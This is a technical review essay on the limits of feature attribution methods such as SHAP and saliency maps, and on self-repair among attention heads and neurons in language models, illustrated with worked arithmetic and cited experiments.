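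Conditional SHAP also dilutes the credit of the input the model does use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows how credit is split this way in a linear model with correlated inputs. Mohseni and colleagues work out the extreme case, where each of $m$ inputs alone reveals the same hidden fact and the model uses only one of them. Whichever input comes first reveals everything, and the rest add nothing. Each input comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit. Adding nine perfect copies of an input would cut its score to a tenth without any change in the model.

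Mohseni and colleagues tested this by adding exact copies of features to a malware dataset. With a detector built by LightGBM, a program for training ensembles of decision trees, the total score of 20 original features fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06. The formula predicts a 50% loss for one copy each. As they added up to 100 copies per group of features, the loss settled at 40% to 50%. With XGBoost, a similar program, the results were erratic. Some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, while others gained.

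These figures are weaker support for the theory than they seem. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by which copies the trees split on, which suggests they retrained the detectors with the copies included. If so, the new detectors do use some of the copies and it is correct to give those copies credit, whereas the formula concerns a model that ignores them. The experiments also measure only the dependence that allows an ignored feature to get a score or a sign to reverse, not these effects themselves. The algebra is sound without the experiments, but it is still unclear how large these effects are in real detectors.

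### Scores for data that nobody measured

In the dementia models described earlier, some attribution went to tests the patient had not had. Kamalov, who calls this phantom attribution, compared five ways of handling a missing source. The table shows the average share of attribution that went to missing sources under each method, with two choices of reference.

| Handling of a missing source | Reference: the average patient | Reference: a sample of patients |
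|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average values | 0% | 17.8% |
| Fill in values predicted from the other sources | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fill in the average values and add a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Leave the source out of the network's input | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The zero in the first row follows from the arithmetic alone. If the filled-in value equals the reference value, adding the source changes nothing, so its score must be zero whatever the model does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives a similar example from a linear model with a reference of zero, where being male scores 0 or −10 depending on whether the data code men as 0 or 1.

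When SHAP uses a sample of patients as its background, it can give a nonzero attribution even to a missing value filled in with the average. Suppose a model's output is $x^2$, because extreme values in either direction are a bad sign, and the background contains equal numbers of cases at −1 and 1. The average value is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the average output is 1. SHAP therefore gives the filled-in value an attribution of −1, as if a test had come back normal.

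Predicted values receive attribution for a different reason. Suppose a model adds two inputs, $x_1+x_2$, the reference is zero, and software fills in a patient's missing $x_2$ as half of $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 4, the filled-in value is 2 and the output is 6. A third of the attribution goes to $x_2$, although everything known about the patient came from $x_1$. This attribution is correct about the model, which does add the filled-in value, but that value is not separate evidence about the patient.

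The same step can also hide compensation. Say a drone loses its camera signal, and the software replaces the camera's position estimate with the motion sensor's. A controller that averages the two estimates will have the same output and the same scores as on a healthy flight. The compensation happens in software that somebody designed, before the inputs reach the model.

Credit for a missing source can even result from learned compensation. In the switch described earlier, the health flag received half of the attribution after the failure because the model used it to switch to the other sensor. Kamalov's networks could use a "missing" flag or a learned placeholder in the same way, for instance to rely more on memory tests when there is no brain scan. Treating all phantom attribution as error would discard this evidence of compensation.

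Kamalov offers another explanation, that a missing test may itself carry information about the patient, since doctors and patients don't skip tests at random. That is plausible in a clinic, but in the main experiment the networks learned from patients with complete records. For the placeholder and the method that leaves the source out, training removed sources at random, so a missing source carried no information about the patient's risk. It therefore seems at least as likely that the network adjusted how it uses the remaining sources, though a curved response like the one in the $x^2$ example is also possible. Kamalov acknowledges that the data cannot separate credit for invented values from credit for the fact that a source is missing.

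Two further results suggest that phantom attribution is connected to how the networks use real data. First, among single missing sources, a brain scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease) received the most phantom attribution, between 7% and 21%, and it also mattered most when Kamalov restored the real values, moving the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases. Second, the networks' performance fell only slightly when sources were missing. Given one patient who went on to develop Alzheimer's and one who didn't, they ranked the pair correctly about 91% of the time with complete data and 88% to 90% with sources missing. Redundancy between the tests would explain this small drop just as well as compensation would.

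### Too few samples

The calculations so far assume exact scores, but the number of groups in Shapley's formula doubles with each added input. An image of 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ groups, so for most models the software can evaluate only a tiny sample of them.

Errors in this sampling can give credit to inputs that have no effect. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' connections were so simple that many had a weight of exactly zero. A pixel whose connections all have zero weight cannot influence the output, yet such pixels made up, on average, 47% of those that SHAP marked as relevant.

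| Samples | Seconds per score | Relevant pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 | 37% |

An exact interventional calculation would give every one of these pixels a zero without looking inside the network, so the explanation Kar and colleagues give, that SHAP does not look inside, is not enough. The decline in the last column points to estimation error, which more samples reduce. Conditional SHAP could also credit an unconnected pixel because it correlates with neighbouring pixels, but that credit would remain however many samples one took. The percentages also depend on the threshold Kar and colleagues used to count a pixel as relevant, since a higher one would exclude more of the small errors.

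Kernel SHAP, a common program, can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. It runs the model on a sample of groups of inputs, then finds the scores that best fit all the outputs at once. Suppose a model with inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ returns 1 if $a$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the sample contains only the groups $\{a,c\}$, with output 1, and $\{b\}$, with output 0. The scores of $a$ and $c$ must then add up to 1 and the score of $b$ must be 0, but any split between $a$ and $c$ fits equally well. If the program splits the credit evenly, the unused input $c$ gets ½. Running the model on $a$ alone would fix the score of $a$ at 1 and the score of $c$ at 0. Programs that instead add one input at a time and record the change in output avoid this particular error, because adding an unused input never changes the output.

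Sampling error can also look like compensation. SHAP programs usually make the estimated scores add up exactly to the difference between the output and the reference. If one source's score comes out too high, the others together must come out too low by the same amount. Across repeated estimates for a single case, the total of the other scores will therefore fall whenever one source's score rises.

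Summing absolute values amplifies the effect of sampling error, because errors that would otherwise cancel accumulate. If two sources had equal numbers of inputs and their scores contained only error, each would get about half of the total. In the speech recognition study, estimates based on fewer samples varied more, especially in heavy noise, so error may have moved the sound's share towards 50%. Error can't explain the whole change, because the share fell below 50% in most models and a second sampling method gave similar results. Repeating the calculation on the same model and case with a different random seed shows how much of a pattern is sampling error.

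## How can correlated data, visual salience or a single training run mislead?

SHAP values can describe a model correctly and still mislead someone looking for a learned mechanism. When inputs are correlated, two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models with very different SHAP values. In images, bright or sharp-edged regions tend to get high values regardless of their role in training. Even a barely trained model gets a full set of values, which can look as meaningful as any other.

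### Equally accurate models with different scores

Suppose the target is the sum of two inputs, $a+b$, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. A model that returns $2a$ and ignores $b$ is wrong by $b-a$, which has a variance of $2-2\rho$. The target has a variance of $2+2\rho$, so the share of it that this model fails to explain is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

If two inputs $a$ and $b$ have the same mean and variance, the mean squared difference between $a+b$ and either $2a$ or $2b$ is 5.3% of the variance of $a+b$ at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.5% at 0.99. If the target also contains some noise, a training set of ordinary size may not be enough to distinguish the three functions. Which one the model learns then depends on chance, such as the network's random starting weights or the random subset of inputs that each decision tree may use. Interventional SHAP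 correctly gives all the credit to $a$ if the model learned $2a$, and all of it to $b$ if the model learned $2b$.

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) show that SHAP rankings can differ widely between training runs. They trained networks to tell virus-infected lung cells from uninfected ones, using measurements of thousands of proteins, lipids and other molecules in only 60 samples. The task was easy, and in one set of experiments every network separated the held-out samples perfectly. But when they retrained with new starting weights, even the molecules with the best average SHAP rank sometimes fell to the middle of a list of 351. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally came near the top, so a biologist with a single run could easily have picked one for further study. They did not test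 how much of this variation came from correlation and how much from having so few samples.

### First movers in boosted trees

Gradient boosting builds a model from a long sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this process turns a chance early choice between correlated inputs into a large difference in their attribution scores. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated inputs, it removes part of the signal they share. Both inputs are then less useful to later trees, but the one used first supposedly keeps a slight advantage, which adds up over thousands of trees.

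If the first input chosen keeps an advantage, the cause must be specific to trees. Suppose each step subtracted a small multiple of one input instead of a tree, starting with $\eta a$. In the example above, both inputs start with a covariance of $1+\rho$ with the target. After the first step, the covariance with what remains is $1+\rho-\eta$ for $a$ and $1+\rho-\eta\rho$ for $b$, so $b$ is now the better choice. Trees may keep favouring $a$ because a tree approximates a smooth relationship with a few constant values, leaving errors that further splits on the same input can correct.

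Caraker and colleagues ran experiments with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. They drew new data and retrained 50 times, then measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting SHAP rankings. They compared a tuned model, a single model with about 15,000 trees, and the average scores of 30 models that differed only in their random seeds.

| Correlation within groups | Tuned model | Very long model | Average of 30 models |
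|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

The very long model was the least stable throughout, and it got worse at high correlations, as the first-mover account predicts. However, the gap in stability between it and the tuned model was nearly as large with uncorrelated inputs as at a correlation of 0.9, and it also predicted less accurately, so some of its instability must have another cause. More convincingly, a second experiment found that within a group of five equally important inputs, the largest input's share of the importance grew steadily as a single model gained more trees.

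Differences can be much larger than a few hundredths on real data. One dataset on breast tumours has 30 measurements, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9 because radius, perimeter and area all reflect size. The stability of the tuned model's ranking was only 0.376 across repeated training on the same data. Each repetition chose the best of 30 models with different settings, so this figure reflects changes of settings as well as seeds. On housing data with milder correlations, the stability was 0.969.

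### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three desirable properties at once. They checked the proof by computer in the language Lean. The theorem concerns overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over many cases, and uses these definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the first is more important in that model.
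- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of inputs, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

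The proof is short because the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption from symmetry. If swapping two inputs would leave the data distribution unchanged, training treats all inputs alike and exact ties never occur, each input ranks above the other with probability ½. Two independently trained models then rank the inputs in opposite orders half the time, since ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½.

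This symmetry argument applies equally to two uncorrelated inputs with exactly equal effects. Correlation makes the problem common by extending it to inputs with unequal effects. The table shows how often pairs of models disagreed in simulations for different gaps between the two inputs' true effects.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
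| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

These thresholds are rough. In another simulation in the same paper, with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the models never disagreed, although the table gives 48% disagreement for a difference of this size. The problem still seems to be widespread, since Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

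Their formula for the size of the first-mover effect is less accurate. It predicts that boosting will use the first-chosen input $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as its rivals, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9, but the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. For the deeper trees, the ratio was 1.2 at a correlation of 0.3, so raising the correlation to 0.9 made little difference. The theorem doesn't depend on this formula.

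The theorem also covers conditional SHAP when the two inputs have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles, but the scores can change much less when the ranking reverses. Suppose the sensors in the previous section have a correlation of 0.9, and the controller returns sensor $a$ and ignores sensor $b$. When both sensors read 4, interventional SHAP gives them scores of 4 and 0, and conditional SHAP gives them 2.2 and 1.8. A second controller that returns $b$ instead reverses both pairs of scores. The ranking changes under both methods, but each score moves by 4 units under interventional SHAP and by only 0.4 under conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP scores change less because the method credits a sensor that the controller ignores, so it doesn't help identify which sensor a particular controller uses.

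### Averaging over models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train many models, average their importance scores and report a tie when the difference between two inputs is too small to trust. Averaging over $M$ independent models divides the variance of the scores by $M$. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between two inputs' importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this difference between runs, getting the order right 95% of the time takes about

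$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. This is 11 models if $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, but about 120 if $\Delta$ is 0.15 of $\sigma$, as it was for one perimeter and one area measurement in the tumour data. With 25 models, the order of those two still changed in 30% of comparisons. If two inputs are equally important on average, no number of models will settle their order, and a tie is the right answer.

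In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced disagreement from 16–19% to 3–4%, although the paper's executive summary gives a figure below 1%. Recomputing SHAP for a single model on resampled cases made no difference, because the variation arises in training. In the tumour data, averaging over random seeds raised stability from 0.376 to 0.862. A more elaborate procedure, which also varied the models' settings and selected models that relied on different inputs, reached 0.925. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of the best of 30 did not help, with stability at 0.339.

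Averaging works less well when the true relationship is curved or involves interactions. In simulated data of this kind with a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for a tuned model, 0.857 for an average over seeds and 0.887 for the elaborate procedure. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models learn different interactions, which averaging mixes together.

An average over training runs describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but someone investigating a drone needs to know what its particular controller does. Suppose half of all training runs produce a controller that uses only sensor $a$, and the other half produce one that uses only $b$. The average scores for the two sensors are equal, as they would be for a controller that averages both. An engineer could conclude that the design has built-in redundancy, although each controller fails completely when it loses the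 one sensor it uses.

### Do the networks differ, or does the method fail?

Scores from different training runs could also disagree because the attribution method becomes less accurate when inputs are correlated. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with artificial maps of sea temperature. Each map had 460 ocean cells, and the target was a sum of one term per cell, so each cell's correct attribution was its own term. They made nine versions of the maps with increasingly strong correlations and used training sets of 1,000 to 1 million maps. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

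Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement between the SHAP scores and the correct attributions, but it made the agreement much more variable, so some maps had very good attributions and others very poor ones. With a million training maps, this variation almost disappeared because all the networks had learned something close to the true function. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the variation, since Krell and colleagues ran each network 10,000 times per map after finding that 1,000 or 5,000 runs gave unstable scores.

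To check whether the scores described the networks correctly, Krell and colleagues set 50 random cells to zero and compared the change in output with the sum of those cells' scores. The match did not get worse as the correlation increased. They conclude that the networks had learned different functions and that the method had not become less faithful to them. The test is sensible for SHAP with a reference of zero, because that version also measures the effect of setting cells to zero, but it cannot show whether a map with 50 zeros resembles real ocean conditions.

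Krell and colleagues found that the more the ten networks' scores agreed with each other, the closer they were to the correct attributions. Agreement is therefore a useful substitute in practice, when the correct attributions are unknown. However, it only shows that training produces similar results each time. The networks that recognised the source of a chest X-ray could all have relied on the same wrong feature, because they would all have learned from the same flawed data.

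Krell and colleagues also reduced the variation by computing scores for blocks of neighbouring cells. This makes sense if the networks differ mainly in which of several neighbours they use. The same method would give a drone's camera and motion sensor a joint score, which would be more stable but would hide any switch from relying on one to relying on the other.

### The horse and the watermark

The horse classifier mentioned earlier comes from a 2019 study by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back to the pixels one layer at a time. For some pictures of horses, the highest relevance scores were on a photographer's watermark. The watermark was common in the horse pictures and rare in the others, so a model could use it as a shortcut. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier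 labelled the car a horse.

The case became a standard example of attributions revealing what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Benedict Clark and colleagues asked whether attributions would have highlighted the watermark even if it had not helped the model classify the images. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carried a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each carried it, so it gave no clue to the animal. In the last setting, none of the training pictures had a watermark.

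The networks in the confounded setting did learn the shortcut. Given one dog and one cat, they ranked the pair correctly 92% of the time when the test pictures had the same imbalance, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks from the balanced setting scored about 89% in both tests.

Clark and colleagues then prepared every test picture with and without the watermark and computed attributions by five methods. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 2 therefore means that these pixels got twice the average score. Four explanations of a high ratio make different predictions:

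- **Information.** If attributions reflect what helps to identify the animal, the ratio should be much higher in the confounded setting. When the watermark always has the same position, its absence is as informative as its presence, so the ratio should be similar with and without it.
- **Suppression.** If the networks use the watermark's pixels to recover the part of the picture underneath, the ratio should be higher in the balanced setting than for networks that never saw a watermark.
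- **Novelty.** If attributions respond to unfamiliar things, the ratio should be high only for networks that never saw a watermark.
- **Salience.** If brightness and sharp edges attract high scores in any network, the ratio should depend on the test picture and hardly at all on the training.

In all three settings the ratio was close to 2 with the watermark and close to 1 without it. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained ($R^2$, as a percentage). For comparison, it also includes two calculations that use only the picture, without any network.

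| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | All three training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| Relevance propagation, ε version | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 54% | 3% | 15% |
| Edge filter, no network | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw brightness, no network | 51% | 0% | 0% |

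The attributions were almost the same whether the watermark had been a useful clue or an irrelevant mark. The values in the last column are larger because the watermark scored highest in networks that had never seen one, so novelty also plays some part.

These results fit salience best, but some of the high scores may still describe the networks correctly. A network that has never seen a watermark has had no chance to learn to ignore one. Such networks ranked 90% of pairs correctly on pictures without watermarks and 87% when half of the pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Comparing signed totals instead of absolute values might also have separated the settings better. In a network that uses the shortcut, the watermark should push the output towards "dog" every time, while in a balanced network its pixels could push in both directions and largely cancel out.

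Given this result, the highlighted watermark was weak evidence that the horse classifier used a shortcut, because it would probably have been highlighted even in a classifier that ignored it. The conclusion was still right, since pasting the watermark onto a car changed the label. Highlighted letters on the chest X-rays are weak evidence for the same reason, since the letters are bright and sharp-edged.

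### How much of this applies to tables?

At least part of the salience effect comes from the choice of reference, which matters for any data, including tables of sensor readings, which have no edges or bright patches. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted coding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it.

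The choice of reference is a likely reason the scores differ between the two codings. For SHAP, Clark and colleagues used a reference of zeros, which is a black picture in the usual coding and a white one in the inverted coding. In a linear model with this reference, a pixel's score is its weight times its value, so a pale watermark gets larger scores when the reference is black than when it is white. If the reference were the average picture, a linear model's scores would be the same under both codings.

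An experiment by Clark and colleagues also fits this explanation. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, using pictures split into hue, lightness and saturation. Every attribution method except Deconvolution gave the lightness values more credit in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether lightness had been a clue in training, had varied irrelevantly or had stayed constant. Brightening a picture moves its lightness values away from zero, so a reference of zero would tend to produce this result in any network that uses them.

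Distance from the reference affects tabular scores in the same way. A sensor stuck at an extreme value will get a large score in every linear model that uses it, whether or not sensors ever failed in training. Two of the five methods still gave the watermark high scores under the inverted coding, which suggests that they respond to edges more than to brightness, and edges have no clear equivalent in a table. Clark and colleagues tested only small image networks with default settings, so their percentages are not evidence about boosted trees.

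For the drone, which combines a camera with a motion sensor, both effects could look like compensation. Blur removes sharp edges from the image and moves bright and dark pixels closer to the average. The image's scores could therefore shrink, and the motion sensor's share rise, even if the controller uses the camera exactly as before. If a controller trained only on sharp images shows the same pattern, learning to cope with blur cannot be the cause.

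### Untrained and half-trained models

An attribution map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot show what the trained network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and checking whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some maps, such as those from Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed when they randomised the upper layers, and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Simple maps of the output's gradient with respect to the input did change.

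Later researchers questioned how much these checks prove. In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of the results came from the tasks. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to it, and the method is then not at fault for producing similar maps. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower layers' strong signals in place. These signals will probably still influence the output, so we should expect some similarity between the maps. The team also showed that meaningless, noisy maps can do well on such tests because they change whenever anything changes.

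Passing the check therefore shows only that the scores depend on the weights. In the watermark experiment, all the networks were properly trained and accurate, yet the attributions barely distinguished a shortcut from an irrelevant mark. The check is more useful for testing a particular pattern than for testing a whole method. If the motion sensor's score rises with blur in a controller with random weights, the same rise in a trained controller is not evidence of learning.

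A partly trained model is harder to judge. In the study of industrial air compressors mentioned earlier, the SHAP ranking after five rounds of training put the level of one compressor first, ahead of the air pressure. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* suggests that such early rankings may reflect noise or the starting weights. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one early version of one controller, and full training changed the ranking only partly. In the same set-up, with three compressors and three demand forecasts, pressure moved into first place, but SHAP still ranked that compressor's level above the first forecast. The slopes of the fully trained controller's output put the forecast higher.

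Retraining the controller from several sets of starting weights, and computing the scores after five rounds each time, would help to explain the early ranking. If a different input ranked first in each run, the starting weights would be the likely cause. If the same compressor level always ranked first, the ranking would more likely reflect a regular stage in learning the task, perhaps because the controller learns to respond to its own machines before it learns to respond to pressure.

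## When part of a model is removed, do the other parts really compensate?

Apparent compensation also occurs among a model's internal parts, and it has been studied most in language models. When researchers disable a part that seems essential to a task, the model often does almost as well as before, because changes in other parts' outputs offset much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Nobody designed it, and it resembles a drone's motion sensor taking over from its camera, since one contribution disappears and others rise. But because researchers can read and overwrite every number inside a language model, they have been able to test what causes the pattern.

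### Measuring self-repair

A language model predicts the next word of a text. It keeps a long list of numbers for each word so far, and its layers add to this list one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and neurons, which each add a fixed pattern of numbers at a strength that depends on the list so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the list to a standard size (normalisation) and computes a score, or logit, for every possible next word. The word with the highest logit is the most probable.

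Since every part adds its output to the same list, the logit of the right word is a sum with one term per part, apart from the rescaling. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution and a part's term its direct effect. The direct effect leaves out whatever a part does by influencing later parts. To include that influence, researchers ablate the part by replacing its output with zeros, its average output or its output on some other text, then record how the logit changes.

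If no later part of the model responded to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly the ablated part's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the direct effect minus the actual fall. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

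### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in 2022, in the early language model GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did much of the copying instead. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Without the name movers, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

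Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables parts of a network at random and so favours networks that still work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

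This result is puzzling because the model had never lost a layer in training or in use, so being able to cope with the loss had no obvious benefit. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a part of the network. They also found that some of the restored logit came from late layers of neurons that normally lower the logit of the leading word. These neurons lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was removed.

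*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one attention head that works this way. If earlier parts of GPT-2 Small predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier parts predict "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for at least 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text and improves the model's predictions overall.

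In the name task, the same head lowers the logit of the name that the name movers copy. Without the name movers it has nothing to lower, so its negative contribution disappears and the logit falls by less than expected. This head and a second one of the same kind account for 39% of the self-repair in the task. It is clear why training would produce the effect in these two heads, since lowering overconfident predictions is useful when nothing has been ablated.

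### Partial, noisy and sometimes just arithmetic

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in several families of models, on ordinary text, to look for self-repair. They found it in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct word's logit. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain it.

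Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the final list of numbers smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 15, and removing it scales up the remaining contributions by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. This result made them suspect that many cases of self-repair were side effects of ablation, although they had at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model.

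### Why an ablation cannot show the mechanism

McGrath and colleagues used a small two-part model to contrast erasure, in which one part cancels another, with true self-repair. A version with partial cancellation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the main part contributes 1 to the logit. The table gives the second part's contribution for three ways it might behave.

| Second part | Main signal intact | Main signal halved | Main signal removed |
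|---|---|---|---|
| Always cancels 70% of the main signal | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Switches on when the main signal is nearly gone | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Rises in proportion to the loss | 0 | +0.35 | +0.7 |

In each case, removing the main part lowers the total by 0.3, so the self-repair is 0.7. But in the first case the total falls from 0.3 to 0, so none of the signal survives, while in the other two it falls from 1 to 0.7. A researcher who compares only the drop in the total with the main part's direct effect would report the same self-repair for a model with a working backup and a model without one.

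The middle column distinguishes the switch from constant cancellation and the backup, and the first column distinguishes those two from each other. An experiment therefore needs to weaken the main signal gradually as well as remove it.

### A graded ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran such an experiment in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The outcome was the margin by which the right answer's logits exceeded the wrong answer's.

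1. Find the core, the one or two neurons in each model that carry most of the verdict. Swapping their activity for its value on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the total effect.
2. Set the core to a chosen dose, λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal activity, at λ = −1 it has the activity from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, where it carries no information about the verdict. If a core neuron's activity is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, its activity at dose λ on the true statement is 2 + λ.
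3. Do the same to the partner statement in mirror image, so that its core has activity 2 − λ.
4. At each dose, replace a later part's activity with its value on the partner statement at that dose, and record how much the margin falls. This is the part's contribution, $E$. It is positive if the part supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a later part is close to a straight line in the dose:

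$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no information, and the slope γ is the effect of the core's signal on the part's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call the part a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution falls as the signal gets stronger, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

One of the strongest counterweights is a neuron in the Qwen model with an "own" value of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The table compares the neuron's measurements for true statements with a line fitted only to doses between 1 and −1.

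| Dose λ | Straight line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −2.95 | −2.86 |
| −1 (full swap) | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| −3 | +1.70 | +2.93 |
| −5 | +4.02 | +3.95 |
| −7 | +6.34 | +4.08 |

The neuron opposes the right answer in the normal model. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) would reduce this opposition by 1.16, which would look like 1.16 units of repair even though the neuron would still oppose the right answer. At large negative doses, the neuron's contribution becomes positive. This can happen without the neuron taking on a new role, because the core now pushes strongly towards the wrong answer, and a neuron that always offsets some of the core's push will then favour the right one.

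### How well does the line fit?

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later parts, mostly single neurons, with the rest being directions in the output of attention heads or layers. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. However, they counted a part among the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, regardless of how straight its response was. A part that switched on abruptly between λ = 1 and λ = −1 could therefore have passed.

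The evidence against abrupt switching comes from doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two further doses, depending on the model. In another test, Ahmad and colleagues left out λ = 0, fitted a line to the two doses on each side and predicted the missing measurement. The median error was 9% of a part's range. If a part jumped from one level to another between these doses, an ordinary line fit would be off by 25% or 50% of its range, depending on where the jump was.

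These measurements are averages over about 500 pairs of statements in each model. If a neuron switched abruptly on each pair, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be close to a straight line. Plotting the response for individual pairs would help rule this out.

The line is also only an approximation. A slightly curved fit predicted the responses at the two further doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, though it gave nearly the same slope estimates. Beyond a full swap, the line usually fails because the response levels off. In the table above, the Qwen neuron's response is steepest just after λ = −1 and almost flat after λ = −5.

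Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because deleting a neuron's activity tends to shrink the final list of numbers, but swapping it need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletion.

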